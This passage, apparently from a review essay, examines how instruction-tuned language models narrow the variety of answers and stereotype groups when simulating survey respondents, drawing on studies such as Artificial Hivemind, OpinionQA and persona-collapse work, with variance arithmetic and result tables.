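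*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that models can describe how opinions are distributed but fail to reproduce that distribution in their answers, and it traces this failure to post-training. Such a model could describe a group as split 60 to 40 and still give the majority answer every time it responds as a member. The paper presents this as a more direct cause of poor survey simulations than gaps in the training data or social bias. Because the model can still describe the distribution, one possible remedy is verbalized sampling, which asks it to list several answers with their probabilities.

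### The same answers from different models

Mode collapse is easiest to see in small choices, such as characters' names. According to *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Google's Gemma models tend to name characters Elara, and other models often use Elias. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, looked for the same repetition in ordinary use. They collected about 26,000 open-ended requests that people had made to a chatbot, chose 100 and had more than 70 models answer each one 50 times.

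When one model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity among its answers was above 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models from the same company produced the same nine words when asked for a motto for a page about success and wealth.

High similarity is hard to interpret without a comparison. The original study compared its pairs with answers to unrelated requests, which are bound to differ. Schaeffer and colleagues found that some pairs of answers to the same request score above 0.8 even when they express different ideas. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains. Neither study compared the models with people. People have described time as a river since antiquity, so the models' frequent use of that metaphor may just reflect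 human habit. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers but gave up because they suspected that most of the submissions were machine-written. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* did compare the models with people and found that the models' answers were more alike.

*Artificial Hivemind* leaves open whether the repetition comes from the original training text, alignment, memorisation or models learning from one another's output. But part of the study bears on preference training. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each of several hundred answers and compared these ratings with the scores of reward models. The scores matched the ratings much less closely when the answers were about equally good or the raters disagreed. When a reward model gives equally good answers different scores, it creates a false difference that a small β magnifies.

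The problem persists in recent systems. Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, found that frontier models often reduce a large set of valid answers to a small standard subset. This also matters to developers because a model learning by trial and error needs varied attempts, and stops improving when every attempt is a version of the same solution (*PRISM*, 2026).

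### More variety in newer models

Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, found that newer models mostly make more varied factual claims than older ones. Newer models should be less varied if post-training always narrowed models and developers kept doing more of it. The researchers asked 27 systems, released between late 2022 and 2025, for essays and explanations on 155 topics. They split the 1.7 million responses into 70 million claims and grouped claims with the same meaning. They measured variety as the exponential of entropy, which can be read as an effective number of different claims.

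This number rose over time in the Llama, Gemma and OpenAI families, but not in Qwen. GPT-5 scored highest of the models, at 2,621 claims per topic. The top pages of an ordinary Google search scored higher, at 3,110, and the method probably understates their variety. Larger models gave less varied answers than smaller ones, perhaps because they memorise more and so repeat the same facts. Giving a model search results raised its score by about 650.

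The trend is evidence against the idea that training must keep narrowing what models write. All of these systems had gone through post-training, so newer methods evidently allow more variety than older ones did, at least in the information models give. The trend is weaker evidence about opinions or characters in stories, because a model could offer more facts about democracy and still have every simulated voter agree.

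*Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (Bafna, MacComas and colleagues, 2026) studies opinions directly, using an annual survey of residents of Baltimore and the surrounding county. The researchers simulated each of 1,271 people who took part in 2025 by giving GPT-4.1 that person's demographic profile and answers to 258 questions. The model then answered 22 questions that were new in 2026. The researchers registered its predictions before the 2026 survey began, so it could not have memorised the results.

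Even with long, realistic profiles, the simulated respondents varied less than the 1,161 people who answered in 2026. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average variance was 0.06 for the model and 0.10 for people. The model ranked the questions fairly well by their average answer (a correlation of 0.71) but poorly by how much people disagreed (0.31).

Part of the shortfall may come from the sampling settings. People with identical profiles often disagree, so real answers vary within each profile. Bafna and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 at a temperature of 0.3, which makes the model choose its most likely answer much more often. This reduces the variation within profiles, whatever the model learned in training. Repeating the run at a temperature of 1 would show how much of the difference between 0.06 and 0.10 remains. Fine-tuning the model on an earlier year's survey improved the ranking by disagreement,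 but the simulated answers still varied too little.

### Whether some groups lose more

A loss that affected every group equally could not by itself explain why ChatGPT's stories about African Americans were more alike than its stories about White Americans. But the same sharpening can enlarge a small existing difference. Suppose a base model tells three kinds of story about each of two groups, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 for the first group and 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 for the second. The table shows the probability of differentiation after training raises these probabilities to a power, as typicality bias would.

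| Power | First group | Second group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (base model) | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.47 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

Moderate sharpening more than triples the gap, even though the training treats both groups identically. Extreme sharpening removes the gap by leaving each group with a single story. Inheritance and narrowing may therefore both contribute, with the model learning a slight difference from human writing and post-training enlarging it. If so, a wide gap in a model's output need not mean that its training text contained an equally wide one.

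Post-training could also narrow the portrayal of some groups more than others. Raters might agree more strongly about what makes a good story about a Black woman than about a White man, perhaps because one kind of story feels safe. The fitted rewards would then differ more among stories about Black women, and training would remove more of the alternatives to the preferred kind.

None of the studies in this section shows that subordinate groups lose more variety than other groups. Wang and colleagues rightly compared each persona with members of the same group, but did not test whether the shortfall was larger for some groups than for others. They base their claim that marginalised groups suffer more on the history of one-dimensional portrayals. Murthy and colleagues included race and gender in their persona prompts but reported no results by group. Bafna and colleagues found that GPT-4.1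 could predict which questions would divide Black and White residents, but their reported results don't compare the variety within each group. The requests in *Artificial Hivemind* were not about social groups.

Wright and colleagues come closest, since their topics included events and public figures from 12 countries. When models relied on what they had learned in training, their answers were about equally varied for most countries and more varied for Ethiopia, Saudi Arabia and Brazil, so variety was not lower for countries with less global influence. Giving the models search results changed this pattern by increasing variety more for the United States and a few other large countries than for the others. The models' claims also matched English-language Wikipedia better than local-language Wikipedia in five of the eight countries tested. These findings concern information about countries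 and may not apply to portrayals of people.

Dhingra cites work by Lee and Jeon for the claim that text about minority identities is more deterministic, which would be direct evidence of greater narrowing for those groups. But in the six-model test described earlier, the models' uncertainty about the next word hardly differed between groups.

A proper test would need, for at least two groups, answers from real members and from models before and after preference training. Model pairs such as Tulu and Tulu-DPO, which Murthy and colleagues used, would suit this test because they differ by one stage of training. For each group, researchers would divide the variety in the model's answers by the variety in real members' answers. If the ratio started equal for both groups and fell further for the subordinate one, preference training would have created the gap. If the subordinate group's ratio was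 already lower and fell further behind, training would have widened an existing gap.

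## Do models erase differences within groups or exaggerate differences between them?

Researchers who study simulated respondents make two criticisms of language models that seem to contradict each other. One is that models make members of a group seem too alike, as Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson found when they compared four models with human participants. The other is that models exaggerate what membership implies, so that a person's politics or religion almost determines the answer. Pew Research Center, summarizing studies that include its own experiments, reports that AI estimates tend both to stereotype groups and to understate disagreement.

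Both can be true because within-group and between-group variation can change separately. If group g makes up a share w_g of the population and has mean μ_g and standard deviation σ_g, and μ is the overall mean, then

total variance = Σ w_g σ_g² + Σ w_g (μ_g − μ)²

The first sum is the within-group part. The second is the between-group part, and R² is its share of the total.

Suppose that members of two equally large groups can each mark any point on a scale from 1 to 5. The group means are 2.9 and 3.1, and the standard deviation within each group is 1.2. The between-group variance is 0.1² = 0.01 and the within-group variance is 1.2² = 1.44, so group membership explains 0.01 / 1.45, or 0.7 per cent, of the total variance. If a model reproduces both means exactly but cuts the standard deviation to 0.1, the within-group variance falls to 0.01 and membership explains 50 per cent of the total,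 although the means are no further apart.

When a model underrepresents disagreement within groups, it can also exaggerate or erase the difference between them, depending on whether their majorities are on the same side. If 55 per cent of one group and 45 per cent of another agree with a statement, group membership explains 1 per cent of the variation in answers. A model that always gives each group's most common answer makes everyone in the first group agree and everyone in the second disagree, so membership explains all of the variation. If the real figures were 65 and 55 per cent, the same model would make everyone in both groups agree, and the difference between the groups would disappear.

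### The stereotyping index

In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) measured how far models overstate the importance of demographics. They used ten questions from the US General Social Survey and 16 from the World Values Survey, which covered 63 countries. For each question, they gave Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B the demographic profiles of about 100 real respondents. One prompt asked for a single answer, and another asked for the probability of each option.

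The researchers also built predictors that used no language model, fitting them to half of the survey respondents and testing them on people from the other half. One looked up the most common answer among people with similar demographics. On the US questions, this lookup was right 58.9 per cent of the time, which the best language model matched, and a logistic regression was right 62.2 per cent of the time. On the World Values Survey, the lookup scored 38.8 per cent and no language model exceeded 27.7 per cent. The language models were much better at reproducing the overall distribution of answers, especially when asked for probabilities, so a simulated survey can look accurate overall while predicting individuals poorly.

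The stereotyping index is the R² of the model's answers minus the R² of people's answers, so a positive value means over-determination. The median index was positive for every model and prompt, and Sonnet scored higher than the less capable Haiku on both surveys. The largest gaps involved politics. Political views explained about 10 per cent of the variation in people's attitudes to gender roles, but 60 to 69 per cent of the variation in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, they explained about 1.5 per cent of the variation among people and up to about 67 per cent in the models.

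Reduced variation within groups could not by itself produce the result for banks. The question has three answers, coded 1, 2 and 3, so a group whose average falls between whole numbers must contain some disagreement. If the average is 2.1, for example, at least a tenth of the group gave an answer other than 2. Because of this disagreement, R² cannot exceed the distance between the highest and lowest group averages when they are less than a point apart. An R² of 0.67 therefore requires averages at least 0.67 points apart, a third of the length of the scale. Among real people, an R² of 0.015 means that a group's average typically lies no more than about 0.12 points from the overall average. The models must have moved the political groups' averages further apart, although they may have done so by always choosing the most likely answer.

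The smaller index values are less secure. Chen and colleagues calculated R² for people from the full surveys, but for models from about 100 profiles per question. In a small sample, group averages differ by chance. If k groups do not really differ, a sample of n respondents still gives an average R² of

(k − 1) / (n − 1)

Chance alone would produce an index of 0.06 with seven political categories and 100 respondents, but almost zero with a full survey. Most of the median values on the US questions were between 0.03 and 0.06. Chance would explain less of the index for attributes with fewer categories, such as sex, but the reported confidence intervals do not remove its effect. The effect is far too small to explain the 67 per cent for banks.

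The same problem affects the paper's estimates of practical harm. Companies use simulated respondents to find and target the group with the strongest opinion. When Sonnet gave single answers, the gap between the highest and lowest groups was typically 2.3 times the real gap on the US survey and 2.5 times on the World Values Survey. It picked the wrong group in 50 and 72 per cent of comparisons, respectively. In 28 per cent of the World Values Survey comparisons, it showed a gap of at least 25 percentage points where the real gap was 10 or less.

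But if 100 respondents are divided evenly among seven categories, and 20 per cent of the population in every category holds some opinion, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 29 points between the highest and lowest categories. A fairer benchmark would be the real answers of the same 100 people. Some of the errors are still too large to be due to chance. In the real survey, views on whether the government or individuals should provide for people differed by under 5 points across education levels, while in the simulation they differed by 74 points.

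### How much is shrinkage and how much is exaggeration

Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, ran a larger experiment that can separate the two effects. They built 14,000 simulated respondents, each from one participant in the European Social Survey. Each persona had 31 attributes: the person's country, nine facts about their life and 21 ratings of personal values. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini answered 15 attitude questions as these personas, and the researchers used the same regression method to predict people's and models' answers from the attributes. The comparison uses the same 14,000 profiles for people and models, so it avoids the mismatch in sample size.

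The table gives averages over the 15 questions, with the total variance of people's answers set to 1. The last two rows are hypothetical. One keeps the explained variation at the human level and changes only the unexplained variation, and the other does the reverse.

| | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation the persona explains | 0.192 | 0.617 | 0.468 |
| Remaining variation | 0.808 | 0.255 | 0.147 |
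| Share explained | 19% | 71% | 76% |
| Share if only the remaining variation had shrunk | – | 43% | 57% |
| Share if only the explained variation had grown | – | 43% | 37% |

Both changes contribute about equally in Gemini, while the loss of differences within groups is the larger factor in GPT-5-mini. Asking GPT-5-mini the same question again restored little of the missing variety. The variation between its repeated answers was only 12 per cent of the variation among people that the attributes left unexplained. Careless or changeable answers also make people harder to predict, but Suchecki and Florès calculate that such noise would have to make up more than three quarters of the variation in a typical human answer to account for the whole gap with GPT-5-mini.

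These figures are about personas, however, and most of the attributes in a persona are not social groups. A model can therefore follow a persona far too closely without exaggerating demographic differences overall, as GPT-5-mini did. Country and the nine facts about a person's life together explained 0.118 of the variation in its answers, compared with 0.119 for people. Its whole excess over the human figures came from the ratings of personal values, which explained 0.351 of the variation in its answers and 0.072 in people's. GPT-5-mini relied most on values that resembled the question. For example, how much a persona valued equal treatment accounted for 67 per cent of the predictable variation in the model's answers about reducing income differences, compared with 14 per cent for people. Gemini did exaggerate the effect of country and the life facts, which explained 0.308 of the variation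 in its answers.

The balance also depends on the question. When asked whether children should learn obedience, the persona explained more than five times as much variation in both models' answers as in people's. For interest in politics, it explained less variation in the models' answers than in people's, because 80 to 89 per cent of simulated respondents said they were "quite interested", compared with 33 per cent of real ones.

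### Opinions that come as a set

If group membership predicts the answers to many questions, those answers also predict one another. Suppose membership in one of two groups explains the same share, R², of the variation in the answers to each of two questions, and nothing else connects the answers. The correlation between them then has a magnitude of R². In the example at the start of this section, it would rise from 0.007 to 0.5.

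Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, found such a tightening when they compared 28 models with the 2024 General Social Survey on 52 attitude questions. A single main dimension accounted for more of the variation among simulated respondents than among people, and the simulated respondents lacked smaller patterns of disagreement. Holding constant the traits used in the personas weakened the links between opinions far more in the models than in people. This suggests that the personas create many of the models' links, as expected from the arithmetic above.

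Suchecki and Florès counted the effective number of dimensions in the answers to their 15 questions, using the participation ratio:

(Σ λ_k)² / Σ λ_k²

Here λ_k is the amount of variation along the kth independent direction in the data. For two questions with correlation r, the ratio is 2 / (1 + r²), which is 2 if the answers are unrelated and 1 if one determines the other. The ratio was 9.7 for people, 5.0 for Gemini and 5.3 for GPT-5-mini. Noise could account for part of this gap, since random errors in people's answers weaken the correlations between those answers. If 30 per cent of the variation in each human answer were noise, the corrected human ratio would be about 7.1. If half were noise, it would be about 4.7, and the gap with Gemini would disappear.

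In *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, Shi and Haupt (2026) simulated 277 professional philosophers with seven models, giving each model details such as a philosopher's specialities and doctoral training. Real philosophers' answers had 1.4 to 2.4 times the variance of the models' answers. The models also exaggerated the link between speciality and opinion. In a survey of 1,785 philosophers, specialists in ancient philosophy were 26 percentage points more likely than others to favour an Aristotelian account of practical reason. In the models, the average difference was 69 points.

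The models were right about some specialists. In the same survey, 78 per cent of philosophers of religion accepted theism, far more than other philosophers, and GPT-5.1 reproduced this pattern. Some of the lost variety may come from the temperature of 0 at which Shi and Haupt ran the models. The human data are also thin, since the 277 philosophers answered only 19 per cent of the questions and some fields had fewer than five specialists. Preference training on philosophers' answers to an earlier survey brought the overall spread of correlations between questions closer to the human one. However, it left one model giving every philosopher the same answer to 15 of the 100 questions, so correcting the links between opinions does not guarantee more variety.

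Xiao and colleagues use the term persona collapse for the failure of a large set of different personas to produce a population as varied as a real one. In part of their test, they measured how many human participants had a simulated personality profile close to their own, and how many dimensions the profiles varied along locally. Qwen3-4B produced profiles close to those of 80 per cent of the participants, but its profiles varied along only about half as many dimensions as the human ones (7.3 against 14.4). MiniMax-M2-Her's profiles varied along more dimensions than the human ones, but were close to those of very few participants. Adding personas, up to 1,100, barely increased the share of participants with a similar simulated profile.

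The models also exaggerated personality traits that the prompts assigned. The researchers measured the gap between personas described as high and low on a trait in within-group standard deviations (Cohen's d). For two equal groups,

R² = d² / (d² + 4)

The models that followed the assigned traits most closely had d values above 6, equivalent to an R² above 90 per cent. Qwen3-32B reached 13.7. Since averages on a five-point scale can differ by at most 4 points, its personas with the same assigned level must have given nearly identical scores. Xiao and colleagues compare these values with ordinary differences between human groups, where d is usually 0.1 to 0.5. That comparison is too harsh, because the prompts grouped the personas by the same trait the questionnaire measured. Comparing the top and bottom thirds of people on a normally distributed trait would give a d of about 4.

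Political ideology explained almost none of the variation in the same models' moral judgements. Models therefore seem to overuse an attribute mainly when the question closely matches it, as with GPT-5-mini and equal treatment.

### An audit in which group differences shrink

*Necessary for What?* (Wang, Shan and Ku, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that models do not generally exaggerate group differences. It tests whether survey organisations need to give a model each respondent's private demographic record. Eleven open-weight models predicted the answers of 1,000 Pew panel members and 1,513 American participants in the International Social Survey Programme. The prompts contained eight of the person's other answers, either alone or with 15 demographic fields.

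The record barely improved predictions of individual answers or of overall opinion, but it did improve comparisons between groups. On the Pew panel, the typical model reproduced 23 per cent of the real group differences without the record and 42 per cent with it. Even with the record, the group differences the models produced were only about a fifth as large as the real ones. A statistical model fitted to the same information produced differences more than half as large as the real ones.

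The models reproduced 76 per cent of the differences in people's circumstances, such as savings and debts, but only 22 per cent of the differences in their attitudes. Differences in attitudes between religious groups disappeared in the typical model, and some reversed. For example, Catholics were 34 points more likely than atheists to say that the federal government is not responsible for ensuring an adequate income in retirement, but seven of the eleven models showed atheists as more likely to say this.

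The researchers also gave the models each person's real answers paired with a randomly chosen stranger's record. People with incomes of at least $100,000 were actually 45 points more likely to own stocks, bonds or mutual funds outside a retirement account than people earning $30,000 to $50,000. The typical model showed a gap of 51 points when people were grouped by the income stated in the prompt, but only 2 points when they were grouped by their actual income. It relied on the stated income and inferred little about actual income from the person's other answers. A model can therefore rely heavily on labels and still make most groups look too similar.

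The variance formula cannot reconcile this audit with the stereotyping index. If the distance between group averages shrinks to a fifth, the between-group variance falls to 4 per cent of its real value, and R² can rise only if the total variance falls by an even larger proportion. The two studies disagree about group averages, and their designs suggest why. The largest exaggerations that Chen and colleagues found involved political views, which the audit's Pew profiles left out. The audit also examined only differences of at least 5 points that the human data clearly supported, so it could not detect differences that the models invented. The shrinkage varied widely between models. On the Pew panel, the median difference was 0.85 of its real size in Gemma 4 31B and 0.01 in Qwen2.5 7B.

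Small groups remain largely untested. Wang, Shan and Ku required at least 30 valid answers from each group, which excluded many small groups and combinations of identities. They suspect that flattening is worse for these groups because models may have learned less about them. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues, 2026) offers some support. It tested two open-weight models on more than 70,000 answers from American participants in the World Values Survey. Adding a persona changed little for most questions but disproportionately distorted results for underrepresented subgroups. This is evidence of larger errors for those subgroups, but not necessarily of less variety in their simulated answers.

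### Measuring lost variety group by group

None of these results shows whether subordinate groups lose more internal variety than dominant ones. The stereotyping index cannot show this because R² combines the within-group variation of all groups. Suppose two equally sized groups of people each have a variance of 1.44. One model gives both groups a variance of 0.72, while another gives them 1.20 and 0.24. The average within-group variance is the same in both models. If the models also produce the same group averages, they have the same R², even though the second removes far more variety from one group than the other.

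The ratio suggested earlier for testing preference training would show this. The ratio, here called K, is the variance of a model's answers for a group divided by the variance of real members' answers. Researchers could run a first test on existing data by calculating these variances separately for each group. The Pew panel in the audit records race, sex and religion, and the 14,000 European personas include gender.

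K would be hard to compare between small groups, because estimating a variance takes more data than estimating an average, and the comparison involves four estimated variances. With n people in each group and roughly bell-shaped answers, the standard error of the logarithm of the ratio between the two K values is about √(8/n). With 30 people per group, a difference in K on a single question would have to be nearly threefold to be detectable. With 1,000 per group, a difference of about 20 per cent would be detectable. Combining questions would help, but less than getting the same number of extra answers from new people, because a person's answers are related. Surveys would have to recruit extra members of small groups.

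Averages near the end of a scale complicate the comparison. On a scale from 1 to 5, a group with an average of m can have a variance of at most (m − 1)(5 − m). This maximum is 4 for an average of 3, but only 1.75 for an average of 4.5. A model that places a group's average too close to one end of the scale also limits how much the group's answers can vary. Researchers should check K on questions where the model gets both groups' averages about right.

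An experiment could then test whether the label causes the loss. Researchers would give a model the same thousand profiles twice, changing only "White" to "Black", and compare the spread of answers. They would ask each question more than once per profile, as Murthy and colleagues did, to account for random variation.

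## Whose opinions models voice, and what prompting can bring out

In 2023, two research teams compared models' default opinions, the answers they give without a persona, with opinion poll results.

### Default opinions in two sets of polls

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) introduced OpinionQA, a dataset of 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center's American polls. The researchers put each question to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs and recorded the probability each model gave to each option's letter. They compared these probabilities with the answers of all respondents and of 60 demographic groups.

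Their measure takes account of the order of the options. Let F_j be the share of people who chose one of the first j options out of N, and G_j the model's probability for the same options. The Wasserstein distance W is the least amount of shifting along the scale that turns one distribution into the other, and the alignment score is based on it:

W = Σ |F_j − G_j|, with j running from 1 to N − 1

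alignment = 1 − W / (N − 1)

If everyone answers "a great deal" on a four-point scale, a model that always answers "a fair amount" scores 0.67, and one that always answers "not at all" scores 0. A measure that ignored the order of the answers would give both models the same score.

All 60 groups were closer to the overall population than any of the models were. Most of the models agreed with the public about as much as Democrats and Republicans agree with each other on climate change. The base models came closest to moderates, people with low incomes, and Protestants and Catholics, while OpenAI's post-trained models came closer to liberal, educated and wealthy people. But the differences between groups were small. The base model ada scored 0.79 with very liberal respondents and 0.82 with moderates, while the post-trained text-davinci-003 scored 0.66 with the very conservative and 0.72 with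 liberals.

On most questions, text-davinci-003 gave a single option a probability above 0.99. For example, it put nearly all its probability on approval of Joe Biden. Its answers matched the most common opinion among liberals and moderates, but not the range of opinion within either group.

Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, extended the method to other countries with GlobalOpinionQA. It contains 2,556 questions from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and the World Values Survey. They tested one Anthropic model and scored its similarity to each country as

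1 − √(H(M) − ½H(P) − ½H(Q))

where P is the model's distribution, Q is the country's, M is the average of the two and H is entropy in bits. The square root is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which ignores the order of the options.

By default, the model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not make its answers most similar to those of speakers of these languages. On some questions it also showed far less disagreement than people in any country. When asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, it gave the economy a probability of 1.35 per cent, whereas 41 per cent of Americans, 49 per cent of Turks and 83 per cent of Russians chose the economy.

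These models are now several generations old. No comparable scores appear to exist for the default opinions of models released in 2025 and 2026, because recent research mostly tests simulated respondents instead.

### How much depends on the order of the options

A model may choose an option because of its letter or position rather than its content. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) tested 43 models on 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a government survey about topics such as health insurance and employment. The questions have no right answer for a model, but the distribution of human answers is known from about 3.2 million people.

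Every model was substantially biased in how often it chose the option labelled "A", so the researchers averaged each model's answers over different orders of the options to remove such effects. The base models then gave nearly equal probability to every option on every question. For example, their answers were about equally even on the question about sex, where people are almost evenly split, and on whether the respondent had given birth in the past year, where most people answer "no". Post-trained models' answers varied more from question to question, but even GPT-4, the closest to real people, was nearer to the census figures than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

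A model that always picks "A" would produce an even split after averaging over answer orders, because each answer is listed first equally often. An even split therefore does not mean that a model expresses varied opinions.

This undermines the rankings of groups. If one group splits 50–50 on a yes-or-no question and another splits 80–20, a coin toss scores 1.0 with the first and 0.7 with the second on the OpinionQA measure, although it represents nobody's views. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern in OpinionQA. Within their categories, answers were most evenly split among low-income, moderate, Protestant and Catholic respondents. They were least evenly split among people over 65 and widowed people, whom Santurkar and colleagues had found to be poorly represented. Models also scored as more similar to countries whose answers were more evenly split. A group may therefore score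 badly simply because its members agree with one another more.

Santurkar and colleagues had also tried other orders and prompt templates and reported that their results held. But the criticism applies to any model whose answers are spread almost evenly across the options, whatever their order. The finding that default answers matched no population well still holds, but claims about which group a model favoured are much less secure, particularly for base models.

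The objection also has less force when only the persona changes. Durmus and colleagues asked a model whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. By default, it gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 0.8 per cent. When they asked how someone from Russia would answer, with the same options in the same order, that probability rose to 73.9 per cent. The model had evidently connected Russia with conservative views, but it exaggerated them. Only about 31 per cent of Russians chose that answer, the same share as in the United States. With the Russian prompt, the model gave "morally acceptable" a probability of 0.5 per cent, though 42.1 per cent of Russians chose it.

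### Many views or many stereotypes

The optimistic view of persona prompts goes back to Argyle and colleagues, who argued in *Out of One, Many* (2022) that language models "do not contain just one bias, but many". They proposed silicon sampling, in which a model answers survey questions after reading first-person descriptions of people from a real sample. If b stands for such a description and a for an answer, the model's overall distribution is

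P(a) = Σ P(a | b) P(b)

By default, P(b), the mix of people whose answers a model imitates, reflects who wrote the training text. Researchers can replace it with the mix in the real population, which corrects for the overrepresentation of some groups. This works only if P(a | b), the distribution of answers for a given kind of person, is also right. Argyle and colleagues reported that it was for GPT-3 in several studies of American politics. Sceptics reply that the model often produces a stereotype instead of that distribution.

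Later evidence for the optimists includes a study by Maier and colleagues, which Suchecki and Florès cite. A model wrote free-text reactions to 57 personal-care products, and the researchers turned these into ratings by using embeddings to compare each reaction with reference statements. The results matched people's ranking of the products about 90 per cent as closely as people's own answers match when they are asked twice. In another study that Suchecki and Florès cite, adding a country label to questions from the European Social Survey raised the median correlation between simulated and real country averages from −0.03 to 0.52. Neither result concerns variety within a social group, and the second would be possible even if all simulated respondents from the same country gave identical answers.

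The sceptics can point to Santurkar and colleagues' attempts to steer models towards the views of 22 groups on 500 contentious questions. For each question, they used whichever of three persona prompts worked best. Most models moved only modestly closer to the groups, usually by a similar amount for each, so they still matched some groups better than others. A more recent test, *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026), compared a faster and a slower way of using GPT 5.4 to produce silicon samples. The faster method did at least as well, but both samples differed meaningfully from the human ones.

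### Describing a group and simulating its members

The dispute rests on the assumption that a model's simulated answers reflect what it has learned about a group. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, tested this assumption by asking for the same information in three ways. Models could give a group's answers as percentages, write out a sequence of 30 answers from simulated members, or choose one option, in which case the researchers read the probability the model assigned to each option's letter.

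The questions came from OpinionQA, GlobalOpinionQA and a new survey in which 346 people said how likely they were to read various books. The American groups included Democrats, Republicans, men, women, Black people and White people. The table gives the average total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's and the group's shares for each answer option. A distance of zero is a perfect match, and giving every option an equal share would score 0.363.

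| Model | Description | Sequence of 30 answers | Option probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | – |
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 |
| Anthropic Haiku | 0.254 | 0.309 | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 |

Descriptions were the most accurate method for every model. Option probabilities, which were used for the 2023 results, were less accurate than an equal split, so those results probably understated how much the models had learned about people's opinions.

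Sampling noise explains part of the gap between the first two columns. Even 30 random answers from real members would differ from the group's true distribution by 0.115 on average. If this noise is independent of a model's own error, GPT-3.5's sequences should score about √(0.291² + 0.115²) = 0.313, close to the actual 0.318. For Opus, the same calculation gives 0.254, well below the actual 0.325, so sampling noise doesn't explain most of its gap.

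Good descriptions are far from exact. On the American polls and the book survey, people who guessed the groups' answers had an average error of 0.250, compared with 0.204 for GPT-4. Meister and colleagues do not find this reassuring, because people are known to be poor at predicting the opinions of the other political party. The models' training data may also have included published results from the older polls, in which case their descriptions would partly repeat those results.

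In the new book survey, models prompted with a Democratic persona overstated how likely Democrats were to read a book. They answered "very likely to read" 25 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent for real Democrats, and "very unlikely" 13 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent. The exaggeration shrank considerably when the prompt also included the group's real answers to five similar questions. This adds evidence about the group rather than drawing out what the model has already learned, and it requires a survey with enough members of the group.

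Silicon sampling normally asks a model for one answer per persona. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* tested this by having GPT-4o answer 100 OpinionQA questions as 100 personas. The average distance from the real answers was 0.46. It fell to 0.22 when GPT-4o was instead asked once per question for the whole population's distribution of answers. Asking for the distribution was still more accurate when the personas were based on profiles of the actual respondents.

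The personas did not behave like random draws from a group. When the researchers asked the same persona the same question 50 times, the answer never changed in 57 per cent of the combinations. GPT-4o also failed to sample properly on tasks with no social content. When told to answer A 70 per cent of the time and B 30 per cent, it answered A in all 200 calls. When asked for a random number from 1 to 100, it gave 42 in 78 per cent of calls.

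Raising the temperature cannot fix this. On some tasks, the raw scores of the two leading options differed by 14, so at temperature T the odds between them are exp(14/T) to 1. Odds of 70 to 30 would require a temperature of about 16.5, but the provider's maximum is 2. Even at that maximum, the leading option gets more than 99.9 per cent of the two options' combined probability.

The sampling failure got worse with post-training. In the OLMo 2 family, the average distance from a requested distribution rose from 0.24 for the base model to 0.32 after training on example answers, 0.41 after preference training and 0.44 after a final stage of reinforcement learning.

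### A test on loneliness

Stereotypes can appear in simulated answers even when the same model describes the group fairly well. *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (Li, Rettinger and Beyer, 2026) compared simulation with description on a question where a common stereotype is wrong. In a 2022 European survey, people aged 18 to 34 were lonelier on average than people over 65 in France, Italy, Poland and Sweden. Three recent models either answered as a person of a given age and country or estimated the distribution of loneliness scores for that group.

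The table shows the results for France on a loneliness scale from 3 to 9. A negative gap means that older people are less lonely.

| Source | Gap among simulated respondents | Gap in direct estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 4 | 0.93 | −0.08 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | −0.23 | −0.95 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −0.93 | −0.37 |

The real age gap was −1.00. Mistral's simulated older people were much too lonely, averaging 6.02 compared with 4.06 in the survey. For Mistral and GPT-5.6 Terra, direct estimates came closer to the real age gap in all four countries.

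DeepSeek is an exception, because its simulated respondents reproduced the age gap better than its direct estimates did. But its simulated French people in both age groups were about 0.7 points less lonely than real ones, and these errors cancelled out when one average was subtracted from the other. Its direct estimates of the group averages were more accurate. Describing is therefore not better on every measure, and Li and colleagues recommend checking group averages as well as the differences between them.

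These results partly support both sides. Models often contain better information about a group than their simulations of its members show, as the optimists suspected. But a persona prompt is a poor way to get at that information and can bring out a stereotype instead, as the sceptics argue.

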